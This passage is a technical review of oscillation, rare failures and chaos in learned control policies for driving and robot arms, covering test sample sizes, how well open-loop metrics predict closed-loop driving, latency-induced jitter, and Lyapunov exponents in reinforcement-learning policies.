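Network size also mattered. With 256 units in each of its three layers, ordinary PPO reached the usual return of −100, then collapsed at around episode 2,000. The constrained version learned the task at that size, but it too became unstable with 512 units, until Song and colleagues shrank the separate network that estimates future reward. All these results come from one simulated task, and the paper leaves open how often the problem occurs in reinforcement learning.

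### How many test episodes a rare failure needs

If a fraction p of episodes fail, independently of each other, then n episodes all succeed with probability (1 − p)^n. If 0.5 per cent of episodes fail, a test of 80 episodes has a 67 per cent chance of showing no failures, because 0.995^80 ≈ 0.67. A 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure requires about 600 episodes. For small p, the number required is roughly 3/p.

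| Failure rate | Chance that 80 episodes show no failure | Episodes for a 95% chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06% | 95% | 5,000 |
| 0.14% | 89% | 2,100 |
| 0.5% | 67% | 600 |
| 0.85% | 51% | 350 |

So a test of 80 episodes would probably have missed the whole rise in the peg task. At the 95 per cent confidence level, 80 successes in a row are compatible with a failure rate of up to 3.7 per cent.

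The formula assumes that each test episode is drawn independently from the conditions the policy will meet, so repeating the same ten starts in a deterministic simulator adds no information. Running 600 episodes helps only if someone examines each one, because three failures among them barely change the average.

A steady average can also hide failures that move from one condition to another. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *ContinualDrive*, studied what happens when developers retrain a driving planner already in service. They updated PlanTF, a neural network that plans a car's path, on one group of traffic scenarios at a time and tested it in closed-loop simulation. In their main runs, a single update changed the result from pass to fail or back in 26 to 29 per cent of the scenarios outside the group the planner had just learned, but the overall pass rate on those scenarios fell by only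 0.6 to 6 percentage points. Over 12 runs, later updates turned 116 passes into failures and 117 failures into passes on groups it had already learned, so 233 results changed while the total moved by only one pass in 576. Some of this is ordinary variation, since planners trained with different random seeds disagreed on 4 to 13 of 56 scenarios.

### Logged data

An open-loop score compares a policy's outputs with an expert's on recorded data. Those outputs don't affect the recording, so the score is the same whether the policy's commands will take effect at once or three ticks late, and whether the plant will carry a light load or a heavy one. A change in delay or load can push the loop across the threshold between steady and oscillating behaviour without changing the score.

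The score also depends only weakly on how steeply the policy responds to errors. A good expert keeps the error small, so the log contains few states in which a steep policy and a gentle one give clearly different outputs. Suppose an expert with a gain of 0.25 controls the loop with one tick of delay, which oscillates above a gain of 1, and the error x in its log stays between −0.05 and 0.05. Policy A outputs 0.25x + 0.05, and policy B outputs 1.1·tanh(x). A's output differs from the expert's by 0.05 at every recorded state and B's by at most 0.042, so B gets the better open-loop score. In closed loop, A settles at a constant offset of 0.2, while B oscillates with an amplitude of about 0.6. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, point out a similar problem in real driving scores, where two paths can be equally far from an expert's path although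 one is smooth and the other contains unnecessary hard braking and acceleration.

Studies of self-driving cars have directly compared open-loop and closed-loop scores. They measure collisions, progress and success on a route rather than oscillation, so they show how well logged data predict closed-loop behaviour in general.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares two benchmarks. NAVSIM scores a model's four-second plan from one moment of a recorded drive, with the other cars moving as they did in the recording. In Bench2Drive, the model drives 220 short routes in a simulator where the traffic reacts to it. Of 15 methods with published results, eight had complete data on both benchmarks. For those eight, the rank correlation between the overall scores was 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order, and only three of the 28 pairs of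 methods were ranked in opposite orders. NAVSIM's open-loop score therefore works well for choosing a promising planner from a list.

Some of its components predict the closed-loop score better than others. The correlation was 0.83 for progress along the route, 0.71 for staying on the drivable area, 0.59 for time to collision and 0.45 for avoiding collisions. The last figure is low partly because all eight methods scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on collisions, so there was little difference to rank them by. An older measure, the distance between the planned path and the expert's, did much worse. Wang and colleagues report a correlation of −0.36 among seven methods, where −1 would be ideal because a smaller distance is better, but the values in their table give −0.14. Neither figure differs significantly from zero. In their survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Guan, Liu and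 colleagues (2026) also conclude that distance-based measures alone are limited evidence of safe driving.

Two of the three inverted pairs involve SafeDrive, a method that beat both Hydra-NeXt and VADv2 on all four of these NAVSIM components but scored 7 and 9 points lower than they did in closed loop. Wang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution, which leads to penalties for slow driving, but their data don't fit that explanation well. The closed-loop scores they used come from a version of Bench2Drive that reports slow driving separately, and SafeDrive also made more progress than the other two methods in NAVSIM. Since SafeDrive leads on every component, no formula that rewards all four can rank these pairs in their closed-loop order. Noise may account for part of the gap, because closed-loop scores vary by about 5 points between runs of the same model and most published scores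 come from a single run.

Wang and colleagues also propose a more general mechanism, which they call the snowball effect. A plan that is slightly slow loses only about 2 per cent of its progress score over four seconds. But over a whole route, the same slowness can make the car miss a green light, wait through the red and run out of time.

A score that ranks different methods well may not show whether a new version of one policy is better than the old one. Li and colleagues tested the same versions of PlanTF in open loop and in closed loop. The final version had a lower open-loop error than the planner in service in 6 of 12 runs, but it did worse on every closed-loop measure in all 12. They then considered a release rule that approves any update with a lower open-loop error. The rule approved 6 of the 12 runs with either of two versions of the error, and seven runs with at least one of them.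 In three of those seven, the closed-loop decline was larger than the uncertainty from the limited number of test scenarios.

In that study, the open-loop error still ranked the PlanTF runs much as the closed-loop score did, with a correlation of 0.77, and it flagged all four runs in which a second planner collapsed. Li and colleagues recommend open-loop tests for detecting collapse and closed-loop tests for deciding on a release.

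*LaWanle* (Gao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) shows that recorded data can miss failures that appear when a model does the driving. It tested driving models on right-angle turns at junctions. Four models planned 86 to 95 per cent of the recorded turns in NAVSIM successfully. When they had to drive through turns themselves, in three simulators built from real recordings, they passed between 9 and 68 per cent, even though the pass rule was more lenient. NAVSIM contains only states that human drivers reached. From those states, the plans of a model called garage left a one-metre corridor around the human path in only 2 to 3 per cent of frames inside a junction. From states that the model reached by its own driving, the figure was 12 per cent.

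Gao and colleagues then corrected each plan in the failed turns by rotating it by the car's current heading error, typically one or two degrees, and 36 of 71 turns succeeded. When they rotated the plans by the same amount in a random direction, only 3 succeeded. The models had given acceptable plans when the heading was right but corrected too little when it was slightly wrong. The fault is in the slope of the policy's response to heading error, which a log of good driving hardly tests.

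Evidence from language-based driving models is also mixed. *DriveHierarchy* (2026) compares how well 15 vision-language models answer questions about recorded traffic with how well they drive in simulation. The rank correlation between the two is 0.66 for questions about a single scene, 0.60 for questions that require memory across views or time, and 0.42 for questions about what will happen next. Two models with almost equal question scores, 45.5 and 45.1, had driving scores of 5.4 and 0.9. However, training the second model on its weakest question types raised its driving score from 0.9 to 8.0, so practice on logged data did improve closed-loop driving.

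Closed-loop scores need checking as well, because the test software is part of the loop. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026), in *Comfortably Stuck*, found that Bench2Drive's default controller can replace a model's steering with an angle towards the next point on the route. They removed this feature and ran two well-known models, UniAD and VAD, on ten routes. UniAD's score fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while VAD's stayed at about 52. A car that steered towards the route points at constant speed, without using its sensors, scored 48.6. A controller that corrects a policy's steering could also hide an oscillation that the policy would produce on its own.

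Bench2Drive's comfort measure checks acceleration, jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) and turning rates in one-second segments, so a stationary car keeps accumulating comfortable segments. Across eight models, the comfort score had a correlation of 0.97 with the time spent standing still. The measure therefore gave higher scores to cars that settled at an equilibrium in the middle of the route. When Aghajanzadeh and colleagues corrected the calculation and scored comfort by distance, the correlation fell to 0.06. *Stabilizing Trajectory Outputs in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via SC-IMM Based Teacher Signals* (2026) reports steering jerk and variation in speed and curvature alongside the usual driving scores. These quantities respond more directly to an oscillation than a collision rate does.

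### Equilibrium checks

An eigenvalue check includes the plant, the delay and the policy's slope, so it can detect thresholds that an open-loop score cannot. But its result applies only to one equilibrium, one set of plant parameters and sufficiently small disturbances.

The simplified peg controller shows how much the parameters matter. With a gain of 0.3 on a surface of stiffness 16, the middle of the range, the eigenvalue is −0.16. A deviation shrinks to under 3 per cent of its size in two ticks, which looks like an excellent margin. On a surface of stiffness 31, the same policy has an eigenvalue of −1.06 and oscillates. The sampling period matters too, as it did for the policy that settled on a fast computer and oscillated on a slow one. Song and colleagues show that for a plant with one state variable, ẋ = a₁x + a₂u, a policy with slope π′ is stable in their sampled model if

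−2/Δt < a₁ + a₂π′ < 0

In continuous time only the upper limit applies, so a check on the continuous equations misses the lower one.

The target may not be an equilibrium. In the drifting peg trajectories, the loop's equilibrium was elsewhere, and the policy only held the peg near the target for a while. The Jacobian at the target can still have every eigenvalue inside the unit circle, because it describes how nearby trajectories move relative to each other, not whether they all drift away together. The first step is to confirm that the target s* satisfies s* = f(s*, π(s*)). Feeding the accumulated error to the policy helps, since the accumulated error stops changing only when the error is zero. Song and colleagues prove that this places the only equilibrium at the target if the loop also meets their stability condition and the policy responds to the accumulated error in every direction.

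Even at a true equilibrium, good behaviour may not carry over to the next part of the task. A car in the middle of its lane on a straight road is at an equilibrium in sideways position and heading. In one of the simulators that Gao and colleagues used, four of the models passed 87 to 91 per cent of straight stretches but only 33 to 56 per cent of turns of the same length. In another, cars started 25 metres before a junction with a heading error of 3 degrees, and the models had removed the error by the time they were 10 metres from the entry. At the junction, a rotation of 4 degrees made three models fail between a fifth and a third of the turns that they otherwise passed, each in only one direction of rotation. A stability check on the straight road would not have detected these failures.

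The restriction to small disturbances is harder to judge. As with a subcritical onset, the eigenvalues don't show how large a disturbance the loop can absorb, and that limit can shrink while they stay the same. Consider the loop

x(k+1) = 0.5x(k) + c·x(k)³

with a positive constant c. The eigenvalue at zero is 0.5 whatever the value of c, so every small deviation halves at each tick. But the loop has two more equilibria, at x = ±√(0.5/c), and any run that starts beyond them grows without limit. With c = 1, the loop recovers from deviations of up to 0.71. With c = 100 the limit is 0.071, and with c = 10,000 it is 0.0071.

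Loops with several state variables can also amplify a disturbance before they damp it. Suppose the Jacobian is

J = [0.9 10; 0 0.9]

where the semicolon separates the two rows. Both eigenvalues are 0.9, so all small deviations eventually die out. But a deviation of 0.01 in the second variable feeds into the first at every tick. After k ticks, the first variable has reached 0.01 × 10k × 0.9^(k−1), which peaks at about 0.39 after nine or ten ticks. If the linear approximation holds only up to 0.1, the disturbance has left the region where the eigenvalues mean anything, although it began ten times smaller than that limit. The largest singular value of J^k, which is the greatest factor by which any small deviation can grow in k ticks, reveals this amplification. The eigenvalues do not.

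The Jacobian at the target also contains no information about a limit cycle elsewhere, and a walking robot may have no relevant equilibrium to check. Engineers can instead linearise how the robot's state changes from one step to the next, but the result again applies only to one gait on one kind of ground after a small push.

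## Oscillation measured in trained robot policies

Most robot arms run two control loops, one inside the other. The learned policy issues a new target tens of times a second, and a conventional inner controller turns the latest target into motor torques hundreds of times a second or more. For the policy, the inner controller is part of the plant. Changing the inner controller's gains, or the policy's rate or latency, therefore alters the closed loop even if the network's weights stay the same.

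### Jitter on a real arm

Bronars, Park and Agrawal (2026), in *Tune to Learn*, measured such effects on a Franka Research 3, an arm with seven joints. Their policies gave each joint a target angle q_des, normally 50 times a second. The inner controller ran 1,000 times a second, and the feedback part of its torque was

τ = K_p(q_des − q) − K_d·q̇

where q is the joint's angle and q̇ its speed. The stiffness K_p sets how hard the controller pulls the joint towards the target, and the damping K_d sets how strongly it resists motion. For each of 49 combinations of the two gains, Bronars and colleagues fitted a simulator to the arm's measured response. They then used reinforcement learning in that simulator to train policies that move the arm to a given pose, and ran these on the real arm without further training.

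The real motion differed most from the simulated motion when stiffness and damping were both high. When the task was to reach set joint angles, the mean squared error was 0.043 at those settings and 0.010 elsewhere. The main failure was a fast oscillation, which persisted even when training varied the simulator's parameters by up to 10 per cent. The inner controller was stable under smooth commands, and the arm oscillated only when the policy closed the loop.

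These gains looked best in an open-loop test, in which the arm followed a prescribed sine wave. The simulator matched the arm most closely at high stiffness and high damping, with less than a tenth of the error at other settings. Bronars and colleagues suggest that a stiff, heavily damped controller hides small modelling errors when the command is smooth but amplifies them when a policy reacts to them. The policy then receives observations that rarely occurred in simulation, and its responses push the arm further from the simulated motion.

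To count these failures, they took the standard deviation of each joint's velocity over the last two seconds of a run and flagged the run as jittering if the largest value exceeded 0.04 radians per second. The median of this largest value was 0.001 for settled runs and 0.675 for jittering runs, a gap so wide that the exact threshold hardly matters. For a joint oscillating ten times a second, the jittering median corresponds to a swing of about 0.9 degrees to either side, and the threshold to about 0.05 degrees.

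The flag is less sensitive to slow oscillations. A joint that takes two seconds per cycle could swing one degree to either side without crossing the threshold. A joint that drifts at constant speed would also pass, because its standard deviation is zero.

Bronars and colleagues then trained new policies to act at 10, 20 and 100 Hz and ran them on the arm as well. Across all the gain settings, the share of runs with jitter fell from 21.8 per cent at 100 Hz to 5.0 per cent at 10 Hz, most steeply between 50 and 20 Hz. These pooled results don't establish a threshold, but each gain setting could still have a sharp one, because the pooled share would change gradually if the thresholds were at different rates.

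### Why acting less often helped

In the earlier tanh loop, halving the policy's rate made it oscillate. That policy commanded a speed, so a longer tick produced a larger correction. The policies on the Franka arm commanded a position, so a joint stops when it reaches its target, however long the tick lasts.

Bronars and colleagues propose that a longer tick gives the joints time to settle before the next command. A simple model shows how this could work. Suppose each command leaves the joint with a brief unwanted motion of size v, which decays with a time constant of 20 milliseconds. The next command responds to whatever remains and causes a new unwanted motion in the opposite direction, twice as large as that remainder. With a tick of Δt milliseconds,

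v(k+1) = −2·e^(−Δt/20)·v(k)

At 100 Hz, 61 per cent of the motion remains after one tick, so the multiplier is −1.21 and the oscillation grows. The multiplier is −0.74 at 50 Hz and −0.01 at 10 Hz, so the oscillation dies out at both rates. In this example, the oscillation grows at rates above about 72 Hz.

A fixed delay in the hardware would have a similar effect. A delay of 20 milliseconds is two ticks at 100 Hz but only a fifth of a tick at 10 Hz. The largest stable gain per tick falls as the delay in ticks grows, so if a retrained policy makes about the same correction per tick at either rate, it has more margin before it oscillates at 10 Hz. It also responds more slowly at that rate, since up to a tenth of a second can pass before it reacts to a disturbance.

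Bronars and colleagues did not test the settling explanation directly, and their experiment changed more than the time between commands. They trained new policies for each rate. The simulator also computed the physics only 100 times a second, so the 100 Hz policies trained with one physics step between commands. The real inner controller made ten torque updates in that time. This mismatch could itself have made the 100 Hz policies more prone to jitter.

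### Extra latency

Yin, Westenbroek and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, found that extra delay did impair a real robot's performance. Their policy used camera images to move a UR7e arm in assembly tasks such as putting a peg into a hole. It commanded a small displacement of the gripper ten times a second, and an inner controller updated the torques 500 times a second. The total latency was about 40 milliseconds, of which image transfer took about 30, processing 5 and the network's computation 5. The arm moved smoothly at this latency, although training had not varied the latency of sensing and computation. When Yin and colleagues artificially raised the latency to 60 milliseconds, the arm jittered significantly and performance fell substantially.

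They describe the 40 milliseconds as end-to-end latency and the 60 as inference latency, which covers only the network. If the 60 milliseconds exclude the cameras and processing, the total was about 95 milliseconds, and latency increased by 55 milliseconds rather than 20.

Either increase could matter at ten commands a second. Take a policy that commands a speed, as in the tanh loop, and let a new command take effect a fraction θ of a tick late. Close to the target, the error then follows

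x(k+1) = x(k) − g·[θ·x(k−1) + (1 − θ)·x(k)]

For θ between a quarter and one, the loop is stable up to g = 1/θ. This limit is 2.5 at a latency of 40 milliseconds, 1.67 at 60 and 1.05 at 95, so a loop with a gain of 2 would settle at 40 milliseconds and oscillate at 60 and 95. The real arm is more complicated, but the example shows that a delay of a fraction of a tick can be enough to cause oscillation.

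The experiment compares only two latencies and does not quantify the jitter, so it does not show whether the jitter began at a sharp threshold between them or grew gradually as latency increased.

### The same policy at a different rate

The Franka policies were retrained for each rate, so they don't show what happens when the rate changes after training. In *LIBERO-RIG*, Cui, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this in simulation with vision-language-action models, networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. The models had learned household-style tasks at 20 Hz, and the researchers ran them unchanged at five other rates, with the same time limit in seconds. They had predicted beforehand that changing the rate would be a mild fault.

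Eight models succeeded in an average of 93.2 per cent of episodes at 20 Hz, 78.6 per cent at 50 Hz and 15.3 per cent at 5 Hz. To look for the cause, a smaller test used modified runs of two models. These models plan a sequence of actions from each observation, and the arm carries out several of them before the next observation. In the modified runs, the time between observations stayed about the same at every rate, as far as the length of the plans allowed. The table gives each model's success as a percentage of its score at 20 Hz.

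| Rate | OpenVLA-OFT, normal | OpenVLA-OFT, fixed interval | π0.5, normal | π0.5, fixed interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Hz | 10 | 80 | 50 | 89 |
| 10 Hz | 74 | 93 | 94 | 95 |
| 25 Hz | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 |
| 50 Hz | 89 | 89 | 96 | 80 |
| 100 Hz | 71 | 71 | 93 | 49 |

Cui and colleagues attribute the collapse at 5 Hz mainly to overshoot. At 20 Hz, the arm completes only about 17 per cent of a commanded displacement before the next command arrives, so the models learn to command large displacements. At 5 Hz, it completes about 64 per cent. When Cui and colleagues replayed one sequence of eight actions at both rates, the hand travelled 4.8 centimetres at 20 Hz and 17.4 at 5 Hz. If that sequence was meant to end at an object, running it at 5 Hz would carry the hand almost 13 centimetres too far. If each new plan overshot in the same proportion, the error would multiply by about −2.6 with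 each plan, so the hand would land on alternate sides of the object, farther away each time, until the limit on each command stopped the error from growing.

The replay also shows why more frequent observations helped OpenVLA-OFT so much. The hand moves at nearly the same speed at both rates, but eight actions take 0.4 seconds at 20 Hz and 1.6 seconds at 5 Hz. At 5 Hz, a new observation after every two actions lets the model correct the motion every 0.4 seconds again. Quadrupling the time limit at 5 Hz raised its score only from 10 to 21 per cent of normal.

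Overshoot is probably not the whole explanation. The model X-VLA commands absolute hand positions instead of displacements, so its errors should not build up in this way, yet it failed every episode at 5 Hz in three of the four groups of tasks. The gripper's timing also changes, since closing takes about six ticks at 20 Hz and less than one at 5 Hz. The losses at high rates need another explanation too. At 100 Hz, π0.5 did much worse when it carried out ten actions per observation instead of five, even though ten actions take only 0.1 seconds at that rate, less than the 0.25 seconds it normally goes between observations at 20 Hz.

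Moderate errors in gain reduced success much less. When every command was 20 per cent too strong or too weak, average success was still 90.8 per cent. With errors of 50 per cent, success fell to 62 and 55 per cent for the two most sensitive models. Moving from 20 to 5 Hz is a far larger change, because each command then covers almost four times the distance.

All these results come from simulation, and they record whether the task succeeded rather than how the arm moved. An arm that swings back and forth around an object and an arm that knocks the object over both count as failures. Failures rise steeply somewhere between 10 and 5 Hz, but the data don't locate a threshold or establish that the arms oscillated.

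### Cycling caused by missing memory

A different kind of repetition appears in policies trained by imitation, which learn to reproduce recorded demonstrations. Many of these policies plan a sequence of actions and carry out several before receiving a new observation. This makes the robot slower to react but often raises its success rate. Zeng, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics*, using four simulated tasks and two on a real two-armed robot. Their standard policy received only the two most recent observations.

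When this policy made a new plan after every action, the simulated robots often got caught in loops. In a furniture-assembly task, the arm kept lining up with a table leg but never grasped it. In a task with a T-shaped block, it switched between pushing the block to the right and moving around it to push it upwards, until time ran out.

This happens because two moments can look identical to the policy but require different actions. Suppose a human demonstrator always pauses for ten ticks before grasping an object. The camera images during the pause are all alike, and in nine of the ten ticks the recorded action is to keep waiting. A policy without a long enough memory can't count the ticks. If it reproduces the recorded frequencies exactly, it waits again with probability 0.9 at each tick. The average pause is then correct, but about 4 per cent of pauses last longer than 30 ticks. If the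 learned probability is 0.99 instead, the average pause is 100 ticks. A policy that always takes the most likely action never stops waiting.

Longer loops arise in the same way. One demonstration may move from position A to position B, and another from B back to A as the demonstrator corrects the alignment. A policy that learns from both can move back and forth between A and B repeatedly, even though neither demonstration contains a loop.

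Executing more actions per plan can get the robot past the ambiguous moment without replanning. If the policy plans just before the ten-tick pause and the robot executes 15 actions, the plan can cover the whole pause and the start of the grasp. More generally, a robot that executes n actions per plan replans at any particular moment only about once in n times.

To test this explanation, Zeng and colleagues replaced the human demonstrators with programs or trained policies whose actions depended only on information that the learner also received. The learner then did best in all four simulated tasks when it made a new plan after every action or nearly every action. With human demonstrations, success rose and then fell as the executed sequences became longer. Adding hidden pauses and repeated alignment movements to the program's demonstrations in the furniture task brought this rise and fall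 back.

Giving the policy a longer memory also reduced the need for long action sequences. In the furniture task with human demonstrations, the best length fell from six actions with two observations in memory to one or two actions with 16 or 20 observations. Results on the real robot were similar. When shaking a single pill out of a bottle with two observations in memory, it succeeded in 50 per cent of trials if it executed two actions per plan and 75 per cent if it executed eight. With eight observations, it succeeded in 90 per cent of trials with two actions per plan and 60 per cent with eight. Each figure comes from only 20 trials, so the 95 per cent interval around the 50 per cent result runs from 30 to 70 per cent.

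An older explanation for why long action sequences help is that each new plan gives the policy another chance to err and drift away from the demonstrated states. Zeng and colleagues found some support for this when data were scarce. With only 100 demonstrations in the furniture task, even the policy that learned from the memoryless program did best with four actions per plan. But extra demonstrations of how to recover from failures did not stop the cycling in policies trained on demonstrations with hidden pauses.

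The results of Yin and colleagues fit this account. Their camera policy received the last five images and imitated another trained policy whose inputs covered only the last five ticks. Versions that planned sequences of actions did worse than the simple version. Yin and colleagues offer a different reason, that contact-rich assembly needs fast, small corrections, and suggest that some jittering is useful there. Their robot had a safeguard that opened the gripper if no joint moved by more than 0.002 radians in two seconds. This detects an arm at rest in the wrong place but would miss one that keeps repeating a manoeuvre.

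Cycling caused by missing memory differs from the oscillation that follows a Hopf bifurcation. It doesn't require an unstable equilibrium, and its period comes from the demonstrated movements rather than the eigenvalues. Lowering the gain would not give the policy the information it lacks.

It also has no sharp threshold when the policy draws its actions at random. If the robot leaves the loop with probability q on each lap, the chance that it is still cycling after n laps is (1 − q)^n, which changes smoothly with q. Zeng and colleagues report that success rates vary with the length of the executed sequence, and they report no critical length.

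Comparing runs with short and long executed sequences can help separate the two causes, because longer gaps between observations usually make a Hopf oscillation worse. If longer sequences reduce the oscillation, that only weakly suggests missing memory, since the Franka arm also jittered less when its policies acted less often. The duration of the cycling can also help, because a stable limit cycle continues until something disturbs it. A robot that leaves a loop after two laps in one run and nine in the next, under the same conditions, is probably choosing at random between recorded actions.

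## Limit cycles and chaos in trained policies

The experiments on robot arms recorded jitter and failed tasks but did not establish whether the motion was periodic or chaotic. This can be tested more directly with simulated robots, by starting two runs from states that differ by one ten-thousandth of a unit and tracking the gap between them. The growth of such gaps gives the loop's Lyapunov exponents.

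### Computing the exponents

In a chaotic loop, any gap of finite size soon runs out of room to grow, so its growth can't be measured over a whole rollout. In 1980 Giancarlo Benettin and colleagues published a way round this. They let the gap grow for a short time, record the growth, shrink the gap and start again. Young and Pugeault applied the method to trained policies in these steps:

1. Pick a starting state. For each state variable, make a copy of the system with that variable displaced by 10⁻⁴. The simulated walker has 18 state variables, so it needs 18 copies besides the original.
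2. Run the original and the copies for ten steps. The policy acts on each copy's own state, so its reaction to the displacement is part of the result.
3. Subtract the original's state from each copy's state. This gives 18 arrows of different lengths and directions.
4. Keep the direction of the first arrow. From each later arrow, remove the part that points along the earlier ones, so that all the arrows are at right angles. Record the logarithm of each arrow's length divided by 10⁻⁴.
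5. Set every arrow back to length 10⁻⁴, place new copies at the tips and return to step 2.

After 100 rounds, or 1,000 steps in all, the exponent for arrow i is approximately

λᵢ ≈ (1/1000) · Σⱼ ln(ℓᵢⱼ / 10⁻⁴)

where ℓᵢⱼ is the arrow's length at the end of round j. If the longest arrow grows fivefold in every round, the largest exponent is ln 5 / 10, or about 0.16 per step.

If step 4 did not keep the arrows at right angles, they would all turn towards the direction of fastest growth and give the same exponent. A single arrow is enough to find the largest exponent, because an arrow chosen at random almost certainly has some component in the fastest-growing direction. *Lyapunov Exponent as Physics-Informed Dense Reward* (Andrejev, 2026) uses this single-arrow version.

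Each round must also continue with the directions that the previous round produced. Suppose the Jacobian at every step is

J = [0 2; 0.5 0]

In a two-variable system, a step can double a gap in the second variable, halve a gap in the first, and swap the two. If every step does this, each gap returns to its original length after two steps, so both Lyapunov exponents are zero. Someone who measured the greatest stretch separately at each step would get ln 2 and wrongly diagnose chaos. *Enhancing Robotic System Robustness via Lyapunov Exponent-Based Optimization* (Fadini and Coros, 2024) uses a formula for robots that can overstate the largest exponent in this way, because it takes the singular values of each step's Jacobian separately. The formula still gives the correct sum of the exponents, which the paper uses as its robustness score.

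### The first measurements, from 2024

Young and Pugeault believed theirs was the first study to measure chaos in trained neural-network policies in this way. They trained policies with three algorithms: soft actor-critic (SAC), TD3 and Dreamer V3. SAC and TD3 improve a policy from stored experience, while Dreamer V3 also learns a model of the environment and trains the policy on runs that this model predicts. They used seven tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, a standard set of simulated problems: moving a point mass to a target, balancing a pole on a cart, swinging the pole up before balancing it, making a two-legged walker stand, walk or run (three separate tasks), and making a two-legged "cheetah" run. Each episode lasts 1,000 steps and earns at most one point per step. For each combination of algorithm and task, they trained three policies from different random seeds and averaged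 the exponents over 20 starts.

With no control, the largest Lyapunov exponent was zero in every task, so the other values come from the policies. SAC and TD3 had negative largest exponents on the point-mass and cart tasks, so nearby runs converged. Dreamer V3 had small positive ones on the same tasks. It held the pole up, but the system kept moving within a small region of high reward instead of coming to rest. On the four walker and cheetah tasks, all three algorithms produced a positive largest exponent and a negative sum of exponents, which Young and Pugeault class as chaotic.

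The table gives the Dreamer V3 results, together with those of a version that Young and Pugeault modified to reduce the chaos.

| Task | Exponent per step, standard | Exponent per step, modified | Reward, standard | Reward, modified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointmass | 0.0326 | −0.0275 | 869.5 | 880.5 |
| Cartpole Balance | 0.0249 | 0.0231 | 978.6 | 970.5 |
| Cartpole Swingup | 0.0149 | 0.0235 | 781.4 | 866.4 |
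| Walker Stand | 0.1688 | 0.0654 | 973.0 | 961.6 |
| Walker Walk | 0.1614 | 0.1405 | 948.6 | 950.7 |
| Walker Run | 0.1345 | 0.1106 | 646.3 | 698.4 |
| Cheetah Run | 0.0337 | 0.0283 | 737.7 | 675.2 |

On Walker Walk, the standard policy earned almost 95 per cent of the possible reward and had a Lyapunov exponent of 0.161. At that rate, a small gap between two trajectories grows by 17.5 per cent per step and doubles every 4.3 steps. An initial error of 10⁻⁴ reaches a size of 1 after ln(10,000)/0.161 ≈ 57 steps, which is about 6 per cent of an episode. Better sensors help little, because making the initial error ten times smaller delays this by only 14 steps.

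The Lyapunov time is the reciprocal of the exponent, here about six steps. Rudd-Jones, Musolesi and Pérez-Ortiz (2026), in *On Distributional Reinforcement Learning in Chaotic Dynamical Systems*, describe it as the horizon beyond which predictions of the state are effectively meaningless. This is a rule of thumb, but the forecast on Walker Walk lasts about nine Lyapunov times because the initial error is so small.

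The chaos also affected the reward. When Young and Pugeault changed the walker's initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees under an SAC policy, the runs visibly diverged after about 50 steps and ended with different total rewards. They then treated the sequence of rewards as a one-variable system and computed its Lyapunov exponent. The exponent was positive on the four walker and cheetah tasks and negative on the three simple tasks, even where Dreamer V3's state was weakly chaotic.

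Chaos can also make training harder. The discounted return weights a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below one. The effect of a small change grows as e^(λ₁t), so its discounted effect still grows with t if λ₁ exceeds −ln γ. Young and Pugeault cite a proof by Tao Wang, Sylvia Herbert and Sicun Gao that above this threshold the return can be a fractal function of the policy's weights, so that a single small update changes the score substantially. For γ = 0.99, which Young and Pugeault used for SAC and TD3, the threshold is only about 0.01 per step.

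### Reducing the exponent during training

The modified Dreamer V3 relies on the randomness of its learned model. Repeated predictions from the same state differ slightly, and in a chaotic loop the differences grow. Young and Pugeault had the model make three predictions of the next 15 steps and added the variance among them to the loss that policy training minimises. Training then favours actions that keep the predictions close together.

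Only Pointmass changed from chaotic to convergent. On Walker Stand, the time for a 10⁻⁴ error to grow to 1 rose from 55 to 141 steps, but on Walker Walk it rose only from 57 to 66. On Cartpole Swingup, the exponent increased by more than half, from 0.0149 to 0.0235, while the reward improved. The averages come from three seeds with no stated spread, so chance could explain the smaller differences in either direction.

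Young and Pugeault also added random noise to every observation. The modified policies did better than the standard ones on four of six tasks and about the same on Walker Stand and Cheetah Run. These gains did not match the changes in the exponent. Performance under noise improved on Cartpole Swingup, where the exponent had risen, but not on Walker Stand, where it had fallen most. This is possibly because the exponent describes whether a single tiny disturbance grows or shrinks, whereas the test disturbed every observation, with noise that had a standard deviation of up to 1.

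### Later measurements

In *GIFT*, Young and Pugeault (2026) measured SAC and PPO policies on the walker and a simulated humanoid, this time using the simulator's Jacobians and 100 starts.

| Task | SAC reward | SAC exponent | PPO reward | PPO exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker Walk | 976 | 0.066 | 961 | 0.046 |
| Walker Run | 759 | 0.084 | 656 | 0.107 |
| Humanoid Stand | 937 | 0.065 | 84 | 0.012 |
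| Humanoid Walk | 920 | 0.192 | 28 | 0.012 |
| Humanoid Run | 282 | 0.206 | 12 | 0.010 |

All the exponents are positive, so chaos on these tasks is not unique to Dreamer V3, but the strength of the chaos varies a lot. On Walker Walk, SAC got a slightly higher reward than Dreamer V3 did in 2024, with less than half the exponent, although the two studies used different versions of the simulator. Across these five tasks, PPO had its lowest exponents on the humanoid tasks that it failed. The motion of a humanoid that never gets up is easy to predict, so a low exponent alone doesn't show that a policy is good.

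Young and Pugeault attribute the chaos to rewards that constrain only part of the state. The reward for Humanoid Walk depends on the torso's height, angle and speed, but does not constrain the limbs. GIFT, a method that fine-tunes policies for stability, cut SAC's exponent on this task to 0.003 without reducing reward, so the task does not require chaos.

A free variable does not create chaos by itself. Flat ground is the same everywhere, so if a walker's policy does not use its position, a walker that starts one centimetre further forward stays one centimetre ahead. Because this gap stays constant, its Lyapunov exponent is zero. A positive exponent requires a feedback loop that amplifies small differences, and free variables allow this amplification to occur without penalty.

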